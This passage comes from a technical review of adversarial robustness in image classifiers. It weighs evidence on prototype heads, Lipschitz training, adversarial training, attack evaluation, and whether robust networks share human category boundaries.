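Any image y within ε/L of x has features within L · ε/L = ε of h(x), and the classifier gives all those features the same label. The whole system therefore has a certified radius of ε/L in pixel space. With a feature-space radius of ε = 0.6 and L = 10, the pixel-space radius is 0.06.

A small L is not enough by itself. Dividing every feature by 10 makes L ten times smaller, but it also makes the gap between the prototypes' distances ten times smaller, so ε/L stays the same. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features has L = 0 and can't classify anything. Finding a network's exact L is impractical, since it is NP-hard even with two layers. A developer can get an upper bound by multiplying together the most that each layer can stretch a distance, but this bound is often far too high. Ten layers that can each double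 a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input makes all ten do so at once.

### A constraint checked on random neighbours

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, tried a cheaper approach. For each training image xᵢ, they made a neighbour yᵢ by adding random noise, then penalised the network if it stretched the distance between the two by more than L:

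penalty = max( 0, ‖h(xᵢ) − h(yᵢ)‖² − L² · ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖² )

They trained small convolutional networks with and without this penalty on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They then froze each network and compared three heads (final stages that turn features into labels): an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine, which seeks the widest possible gap between categories, and GLVQ with one prototype per category. This gave six classifiers for each dataset.

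On MNIST, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.20, while every classifier without the penalty fell to nearly zero. It was also the most robust on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, the support vector machine with the penalty did better under PGD over most of the useful range.

None of these figures is a certified accuracy. With the target L set at 0.032, the networks violated the constraint on 25% of the sampled pairs for MNIST, 55% for Imagenette and 95% for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the average stretch was 0.081, two and a half times the target. Khan and colleagues state that ε/L is therefore not a certified radius. A heavier penalty reduced the violations but also lowered clean accuracy. On Imagenette, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 cut violations from 98% to 13% and clean accuracy from 76% to 31%.

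A network could satisfy the constraint on every sampled pair and still be easy to attack, because random noise rarely points in the worst direction. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 pixel values, a random change typically shifts the score 1/55 as much as the worst change of the same length, so sampling would underestimate the score's sensitivity by that factor.

### Memories that change from features into prototypes

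Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield reached prototypes by a different route. Their dense associative memory, from 2016, extends the Hopfield network, a model that stores patterns and recalls the one most like its input. In a simplified form, a stored vector ξ contributes to the decision in proportion to a power of its match with the input:

contribution = (ξ · x)ⁿ

The power n controls how many memories influence a decision. Suppose one memory matches the input at 0.9 and ten others at 0.6. With n = 2, the ten contribute 3.6 together and the close match only 0.81. With n = 20, the close match outweighs the other ten combined by more than 300 to 1.

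When Krotov and Hopfield trained such networks on handwritten digits, the memories changed with the power n. At low n, they resembled features, meaning stroke fragments that many digits share, and the network combined many of them to recognise a digit. At high n, they resembled prototypes of whole digits, and one or a few close matches decided the label.

In a 2018 paper, the two researchers reported that this shift also affects adversarial inputs. Digits on the decision boundary of a high-power network looked ambiguous to people, and adversarial images made for low-power networks did not fool high-power ones. The first result is more interesting because it suggests that an attacker has to change what a person sees. The second is weaker evidence because a stronger attack might have transferred. The experiments also used only digits, where comparing images pixel by pixel already works fairly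 well, and the paper gave no certificate of robustness.

### Which part brings the robustness

Storing prototypes is not enough to make a classifier robust, as experiments by Saralajew and colleagues show. Besides GLVQ, they trained a soft version that turns squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities with softmax and learns by minimising cross-entropy, as ordinary networks do. It labelled 98.3% of clean MNIST digits correctly, more than GLVQ. Under PGD with a budget of 0.3, its accuracy fell to zero, while GLVQ's was still 83.6%. Both classifiers store prototypes, so the difference must come from how they use and train the prototypes.

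One possible reason is that cross-entropy loss can fall as a classifier becomes more confident, even if the margin doesn't widen. In the two-mean example, moving the prototypes from 1 and −1 on the first feature to 10 and −10 leaves the boundary where it was, and the dog at (0.6, 2) is still 0.6 away from it. But the dog's log-odds under the soft version rise from 2.4 to 24, so the cross-entropy loss falls almost to zero. The GLVQ loss gets worse, rising from −0.11 to −0.06, because it divides the difference between the two distances by their sum.

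Khan and colleagues' six classifiers allow a finer comparison, because the three heads use the same frozen features. One of their attacks searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label, so a larger change means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, with penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 0.91 | 1.79 | not compared here | not compared here |
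| GLVQ head | 1.57 | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.194 |

On MNIST, the Lipschitz penalty nearly doubled the change needed to fool the classifier with either head, while switching from the linear head to GLVQ raised it by about 70%. These results don't support Khan and colleagues' conclusion that the head matters more than the penalty. Their conclusion fits CIFAR-10 better, where the penalty had no effect by this measure and fooling GLVQ still took clearly larger changes than fooling the linear heads. The measure is also noisy, since the figure for an unchanged linear classifier on Imagenette went from 0.36 in one run to 0.46 in another, a bigger difference than the penalty made to GLVQ on that dataset.

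Adversarial training has a much larger effect than either. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines it with prototypes in a method called Adv-DPNP. Each category's prototype is also its weight vector. The loss pulls features towards the right prototype and pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. Attacked images train the feature extractor, but only clean images update the prototypes, so attacks can't shift them. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

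| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39% | 0% | 76.24% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adversarial training without special prototypes accounts for nearly all of the robustness. Adv-DPNP beats TRADES in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 it is slightly behind AT-HE, which fixes the lengths of the features and weight vectors. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger, about one to two points.

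Adv-DPNP was only one point more accurate under attack than plain adversarial training, even though its prototypes were spread almost ideally. The average angle between a category's prototype and the nearest other prototype was 95 degrees, close to the 96 degrees of a perfect simplex with ten categories. With plain adversarial training, the corresponding angle between weight vectors was 74 degrees. Spreading the prototypes out widens the gaps in feature space, but the difficulty of an attack also depends on how far small pixel changes move the features.

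Prototype networks for text seem to offer better evidence for the claim. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) replaced the final layer of three language models (BERT, BART and Electra) with one that scores a text by its distances to between 2 and 64 learned prototypes. They attacked the models with five programs that misspell words or swap in synonyms, such as "wind" for "breeze". On news articles, encyclopedia entries and film reviews, the prototype versions resisted the attacks better in all 45 comparisons. For BERT on news articles, the success rate of TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, fell from 88.8% to 70.5%.

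All five programs worked without access to the model's weights, so these tests don't show what an attacker with full access could do. Such programs typically try changes and measure how the model's scores respond. A new head may make the scores less informative, which would slow the search even if the boundaries were no farther away. Sourati and colleagues also found that training on attacked texts generally helped more than the prototypes did, and that networks with few prototypes or very tight clusters were less robust. If closeness to a single central prototype provided the protection, tighter clusters should have helped.

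### Attacks that do not take the defence into account

A defence can also look robust because the attack is badly suited to it. If the prototypes in the soft prototype classifier move out to 50 and −50, the dog at (0.6, 2) has log-odds of 120, and single-precision arithmetic rounds the probability of "cat" to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and fails to change the dog's label, although the boundary is still only 0.6 away. An attacker who followed the gradient of the difference between the two squared distances would cross it easily.

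Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to catch such failures. It runs four attacks without manual tuning, and one of them uses no gradients. Khan and colleagues report that Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published defences whose output involves no randomness. In 48 cases, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight.

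One of the eight was a prototype method by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), who trained a network to gather each category's features around its own prototype, far from the others. They reported 32% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but AutoAttack reduced this to less than 1%. Adv-DPNP was tested against AutoAttack from the start, which makes its modest figures more credible.

Khan and colleagues ran PGD only once per image, without restarts, and didn't use AutoAttack. They also attacked the GLVQ head through the GLVQ loss and the linear heads through cross-entropy, so some of the difference between heads may come from the attacks. Both kinds of head could be tested with AutoAttack, which Voráček and Hein ran on their L∞ classifiers by treating the negative distance to each category's nearest prototype as its logit.

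Khan and colleagues also report that in preliminary runs with L = 1, they mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase. The attack was then partly directed at increasing the penalty, which has no effect on the label, so the classifier looked much more robust than it was. An earlier conference version, Khalid and Paaßen's *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (2026), also used L = 1 and reported a clear advantage for GLVQ with the penalty, against single-step attacks only. Khan and colleagues do not say whether the mistake affected those published runs. But they found that the penalty hardly ever applies when L is above about 0.7, so it probably doesn't explain the advantage.

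Detectors based on class means face a similar problem. Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, with each direction scaled by how much ordinary features vary along it:

M(x) = min over k of (h(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₖ)

Here Σ is the covariance of the features within categories, and the detector rejects inputs with a large M(x). This should catch an attack that pushes features 50 standard deviations along a direction in which the data barely vary. The detector worked well against attacks that aimed only to change the label. But an attacker who knows about it can also lower M(x) by moving the features toward the wrong category's mean, as a feature-matching attack would. Carlini and Wagner (2017) adapted the attack's loss to each of ten earlier detectors and defeated them all, including one that compared features with those of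 stored training examples.

The half-gap bound gives a detector that an adapted attack can't defeat. If an attacker changes an input's label by altering the input by at most ε, the altered input lies within ε of an image with a different label, so its half-gap can't exceed ε. A system that rejects every input with a half-gap of ε or less will therefore catch every such attack. Saralajew and colleagues tried this on MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.3, and the system also rejected about 20% of the unaltered digits. Many of these resembled another digit, such as a 9 close to a prototype of a 4. The guarantee depends on distances in pixel space, so adding a deep feature extractor would remove it unless L is known.

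### The cost in accuracy

Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests defences with AutoAttack. It compared each model's clean accuracy with that of the best ordinary model for the same images, and with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The figures in the table are averages.

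| Images and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 points | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 points | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 points | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

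The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best ordinary models are often larger or were trained on more data. For a network that would otherwise mislabel 4% of images, losing 7.6 points nearly triples the number of errors. The estimate is still rough, since about half of the matches use a related design rather than the same one. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the gap for CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points, while the gaps for CIFAR-10 grew slightly.

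The averages also include weak early models. The ten most robust models for CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget averaged 93.7% on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.3% under attack. For CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models were still 21.2 points behind. The newest models in the comparison date from 2024, so later methods may have narrowed these gaps.

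## Whether robust classifiers share human category boundaries

A robust classifier keeps its label when someone alters a photograph slightly, but it may still draw the boundary between two categories in a different place from people. Suppose one feature separates dogs from cats, with all the dogs in the data between 0.9 and 1.1 and all the cats between −1.1 and −0.9. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, an attacker can bring a dog down to 0.6 and a cat up to −0.6, so any boundary between those two values gives perfect accuracy under attack. If people draw the line at 0.5, a classifier with its boundary at −0.5 is just as robust as one that agrees with them, but it labels everything between −0.5 and 0.5 "dog", where people see cats.

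### Recognisable images from robust networks

Searching for the input that an ordinary network scores highest often produces a texture or a repeated pattern. Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran the same kind of search on adversarially trained classifiers and got recognisable pictures. Using one classifier per image collection, they generated new images, filled in missing parts, turned one kind of object into another and increased the resolution of small pictures. The classifiers had been trained only to label images, and each task was done only by following the gradient that raises a category's score.

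*MAGIC* (2022) cites two explanations. Adversarial training may make a network learn higher-level features, from which a search can rebuild an image, or it may keep the network's gradients closer to the set of natural images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) steers an image generator with the gradients of a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, and reports better images.

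These results show that raising a robust network's score for "dog" adds things that people associate with dogs. They don't show where the network's boundary for "dog" lies, because the search moves towards the inside of the decision region. In the one-feature example, the search would move towards higher values for both classifiers, even though their boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5.

### Changes that alter what people report

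Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the edges of categories more directly. They altered photographs to change the label given by a ResNet50, then showed each result for 200 milliseconds to people, who chose among nine categories such as dog, bird and crab. The main comparison limited the changes to an L2 distance of 30 or less. A change of 30 spread evenly over all 150,528 pixel values would shift each by about 8% of the brightness range. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 does not stop people from recognising an object.

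Image changes designed on an ordinary ResNet50 had almost no effect on how people categorized the images. Changes designed on a network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original category. When these changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, had no such effect. Steering images towards the average features of 60 photographs of a new category, which is a class mean, also worked, though less well on average.

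The match with people was incomplete. People needed a change about twice as large as a second network of the same kind did to lose the same amount of accuracy. The kind of robustness also mattered. Networks trained with a budget of 10 were somewhat less effective at changing people's answers than those trained with a budget of 3, and networks trained with an L∞ budget were significantly less effective than those trained with an L2 budget.

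Perturbations from ordinary networks do affect people, but it takes more sensitive tests to detect the effect. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut short further processing. They then chose between two names, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations came from ten ordinary networks and changed pixel values by up to 32/255. People made more errors with these perturbations than with the same ones added upside down. In another test neither name was right, as with an aeroplane altered towards "dog", and people chose the attacker's category more often than chance, which a general loss of image quality would not explain.

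*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same brief-viewing experiment, with the same numbers of participants. The perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down version, an average difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.66). Part of this increase may come from perturbations that hide important details. When people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, their error rate was still 13.5% with the adversarial version, compared with 8.9% with the control.

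The same researchers then removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. About 390 people in each of three experiments saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. People's choices matched the networks' output roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance. In the most convincing experiment, one version had been altered towards "elephant" and the other towards "clock", and people's preference depended on which of the two they were asked about, so they can't simply have picked the less distorted picture.

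At 2/255 the effect was small, with a d of about 0.2. In the experiment with two target categories, people chose the predicted version 52% of the time at this budget, while a network not used to make the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when naming a single altered picture, even at 16/255. Perturbations from ordinary networks therefore bias people's choices in close comparisons without changing the category they assign to a picture, whereas perturbations from Gaziv and colleagues' robust networks often did change it.

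Other work has disputed how much such agreement means. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines give to fooling images and other adversarial pictures. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. It fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of pictures and answer options. People may have guessed from superficial features, such as colour. This objection is weaker against the elephant-and-clock experiment, where both pictures came from the same photograph, and against Gaziv and colleagues' result, where people chose from nine categories.

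### Images that make two models disagree

On ordinary photographs, accurate classifiers mostly give the same labels as people and as each other, so such photographs can't show which classifier has the more human boundaries. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed testing models on images that force them apart. A controversial stimulus is an image that one model, A, confidently places in category a while another, B, confidently places it in category b. Its score is

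c(x) = min{ p_A(a | x), 1 − p_A(b | x), p_B(b | x), 1 − p_B(a | x) }

The researchers started from random noise and changed the image to raise the score, which is high only if each model detects its own category and rejects the other's. They kept images that scored at least 0.75. Nobody has to assume in advance what an image shows. A person can't agree with both models, so their answer counts against at least one.

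Golan and colleagues compared nine models of handwritten digits and seven models of CIFAR-10 categories. People rated how likely each digit or object was to be present in an image, and could rate several as likely, or none. When two ordinary classifiers disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, so both classifiers were wrong. When one of them was adversarially trained, the image sometimes showed traces of the category that classifier had chosen.

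Models that learn what images of each category look like, and not only how to tell categories apart, predicted people's ratings best. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks came second to such a model, though they did about as well on the controversial images alone. On digits, the network trained with an L2 budget predicted people's ratings significantly better than the one trained with L∞. No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the other participants' ratings did.

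A classifier learns only to tell its own categories apart, so meaningless images are a somewhat unfair test of its boundaries. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched only images from BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that the results would contain object-like forms.

The researchers used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained with an L∞ budget of 4/255. For each of the six possible pairs, they assigned the two networks different categories from a list of eight, including lion, race car and container ship. They kept three images for each of the 56 possible assignments, which gave 1,008 images in total. Sixty people each judged 168 images, choosing between the two networks' labels and stating how sure they were, so every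 image received ten answers.

| Who is compared with a participant | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made with that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| Another participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

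The four figures in the first row, which looks like the most damaging result, must average 50% however close the networks are to people. The two networks in a pair give opposite labels, and the participant has to pick one of those labels, so every answer agrees with exactly one network. The same applies to any selection of the images. This explains why agreement stayed near 50%, as Reznik and colleagues point out, even when all ten participants gave the same answer or when people felt certain.

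The design allowed the four networks' figures to differ widely. In simulations where one network's boundaries matched people's, that network agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers, and the other three would then have averaged about 38%. The actual figures are close together, so none of the four networks stands out as having human boundaries. But the figures could be the same whether all four networks' boundaries were fairly close to people's or all were far from them.

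The 17 other networks provide better evidence because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images, so the design did not fix how often they would agree with people. Their agreement with participants ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%. Two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, which was 14 percentage points more often than a network and a participant did (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0 points). Since guessing gives 50%, the networks were only a little over half as far above chance as another person would be. A network that always gave the majority's answer could have agreed with participants more than 81.3% of the time, because individual participants make idiosyncratic choices. Among these 17, the networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a moderate link.

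The selection of images still favours people in this comparison, because the researchers chose pictures that divide robust networks. The 17 networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time. A collection built to divide people would have lowered the 81.3% figure for people instead. The 67.3% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often robust networks and people disagree about ordinary photographs, but it shows that people largely agree on many object-like pictures that robust networks classify differently.

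The study also does not show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people, because it included no ordinary networks for comparison. All 21 networks were built for L∞ budgets, which gave weaker results than L2 budgets in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments and in Golan and colleagues' test on digits.

### Changes that people see and a classifier misses

An adversarial perturbation usually changes the network's label but not a person's, though the reverse can also happen. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls an input an invariance-based adversarial example if people put it in a different category from the original but the network's output stays the same.

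They built an image classifier that can run backwards, so that its final list of numbers determines the input exactly. The first 1,000 numbers are the logits for the ImageNet categories, and the classifier ignores the rest when it chooses a label. The researchers took the logits from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(logits of the first image, remaining numbers of the second)

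The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but got the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. The network classified ordinary ImageNet photographs about as well as a ResNet18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a standard ResNet152. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to get the label right, but not for using all the evidence that people would.

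With no limit on the size of the change, the difference between ordinary and invariance-based adversarial examples is partly a matter of description. A picture that looks like a dog but gets a cat's logits is an ordinary adversarial example if it was made from a dog photograph, and an invariance-based one if it was made from a cat photograph. Limiting the size of the change makes the two failures distinct, and adversarial training can then make the invariance-based failure worse.

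In the one-feature example, raising the budget from 0.3 to 0.8 leaves only the boundaries between −0.1 and 0.1 perfectly robust. People's boundary at 0.5 is no longer among them. A dog at 0.9 needs to move only 0.4 before people call it a cat, but a network that is robust at 0.8 must go on calling it a dog. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define this distance for any image as the size of the smallest change that alters its category for people:

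ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that people put x + δ in a different category

A network trained with a budget below ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that would make people label image x differently, may still react to changes that people consider irrelevant. If the budget is larger, a network that meets it has to ignore a change that people consider decisive. No single budget suits every image, because ε* varies between images and ordinary norms don't match human perception. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of only 19, while random noise of the same size left the goldfinch easy to recognise.

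They measured the effect on handwritten digits by looking for changes within an L∞ budget that would make people read a different digit. An automated method made the changes using the most similar training image of another digit as a guide, and people also made changes by hand. A change succeeded if more than 70% of the people asked agreed on the new digit.

| L∞ budget | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
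|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network in their test had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the altered digits, its labels matched people's for 60% of the automated changes and 12% of those made by hand. Most of these errors follow from the guarantee. If 87% of digits have a guaranteed label and 88% can become another digit within the budget, at least 75% have both properties. The network's label for those digits can't change within the budget, so it must mislabel the altered versions. At a budget of 0.5 the guarantee would be absurd, because any digit could be turned into a uniform grey square.

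This also affects the usual budget of 0.3, at which one network described earlier had a certified accuracy of 92.0%. If about a quarter of digits can change category within that budget, the network's guarantee for at least 18% of all digits also covers pictures of a different digit, so a higher certified accuracy at that budget is not always an improvement.

Tramèr and colleagues found that digit networks that were more resistant to ordinary attacks disagreed with people more often about the altered images. Even networks trained with L∞ budgets below 0.1 disagreed more often than undefended ones, which suggests that training can make a network ignore more than the budget requires. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported this pattern. The evidence comes from digits, the only images for which networks withstand such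 large budgets. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 is probably too small to change what most photographs show, so this kind of excessive invariance is unlikely to explain much of Reznik and colleagues' result.

A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. Such a measure would have to place every image closer to all members of its own category than to any member of another. Anyone who had it could label every image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

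### Whether transfer and disagreement can both hold

Gaziv and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Reznik and colleagues, because two observers can respond to the same changes and still categorize pictures differently. Suppose a person and a network each have a flat boundary between two categories, the boundaries cross at 60 degrees, and a picture lies 1 unit from each. The shortest change that reaches the network's boundary has a length of 1. It moves the picture only 0.5 units towards the person's boundary, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so it has to be twice as large before the person reports the new category. Yet if pictures are spread evenly in all directions around the crossing, the person and the network disagree on a third of them (60/180). A search for controversial images would select pictures from the wedges between the boundaries, where the two always disagree.

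This angle happens to reproduce both the factor of two and the 67% agreement, but it is only an illustration, because the two studies used different networks and Reznik and colleagues' images were not evenly spread. For an ordinary network, the angle would be much closer to 90 degrees, as expected if the network relies on non-robust features that people hardly notice.

The transfer experiments show that robust networks share some of the directions in which people's judgements change. I find no good reason to doubt this for L2-trained networks.

 

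The controversial images show that adversarial training does not determine where a classifier's categories end. It constrains labels only near the training photographs, and the images that people and networks classify differently can be far from any of those photographs.

### What measurement would settle it

A decisive experiment would measure the boundaries directly and vary only the training. Researchers could train the same network several times at each of a range of L2 and L∞ budgets, including zero. They would then use a generator that none of the tested networks had influenced to make series of pictures that change gradually from one category to another, as Hu and colleagues did with ducks and rabbits. They would record where each person's and each network's label changes, allowing "neither" as an answer.

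Researchers could then compare the gap between a network's boundary and the average person's with the gap between one person's boundary and the average of the rest. If robust training gives networks human boundaries, the network's gap should shrink to the size of the human gap as the perturbation budget grows. If it levels off well above that, robust training brings only partial agreement. If it shrinks and then widens, that would show that the budget has exceeded ε* for many pictures.

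*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that images on a network's boundary also divide people, and reports that a small amount of data on people's choices is enough to fit networks to individual differences. But disagreement among people isn't enough to show that they share the network's boundary, because people also disagree when a picture shows nothing recognisable.

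Gradual series could miss isolated places where a network fails, so the experiment would also need controversial images. With these images the comparison is uneven, because researchers can search for a particular network's weaknesses but not yet for a particular person's. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have similar weaknesses that nobody has found. A search guided by people's own responses might find them. *MAME* does this for metamers, which are physically different inputs that a person or a network processes as the same. If a similar search found pictures that one person labels confidently and everyone else labels differently, the networks' failures on images made to target them would seem less specific to machines. The lower agreement of the 17 untargeted networks would still need another explanation.
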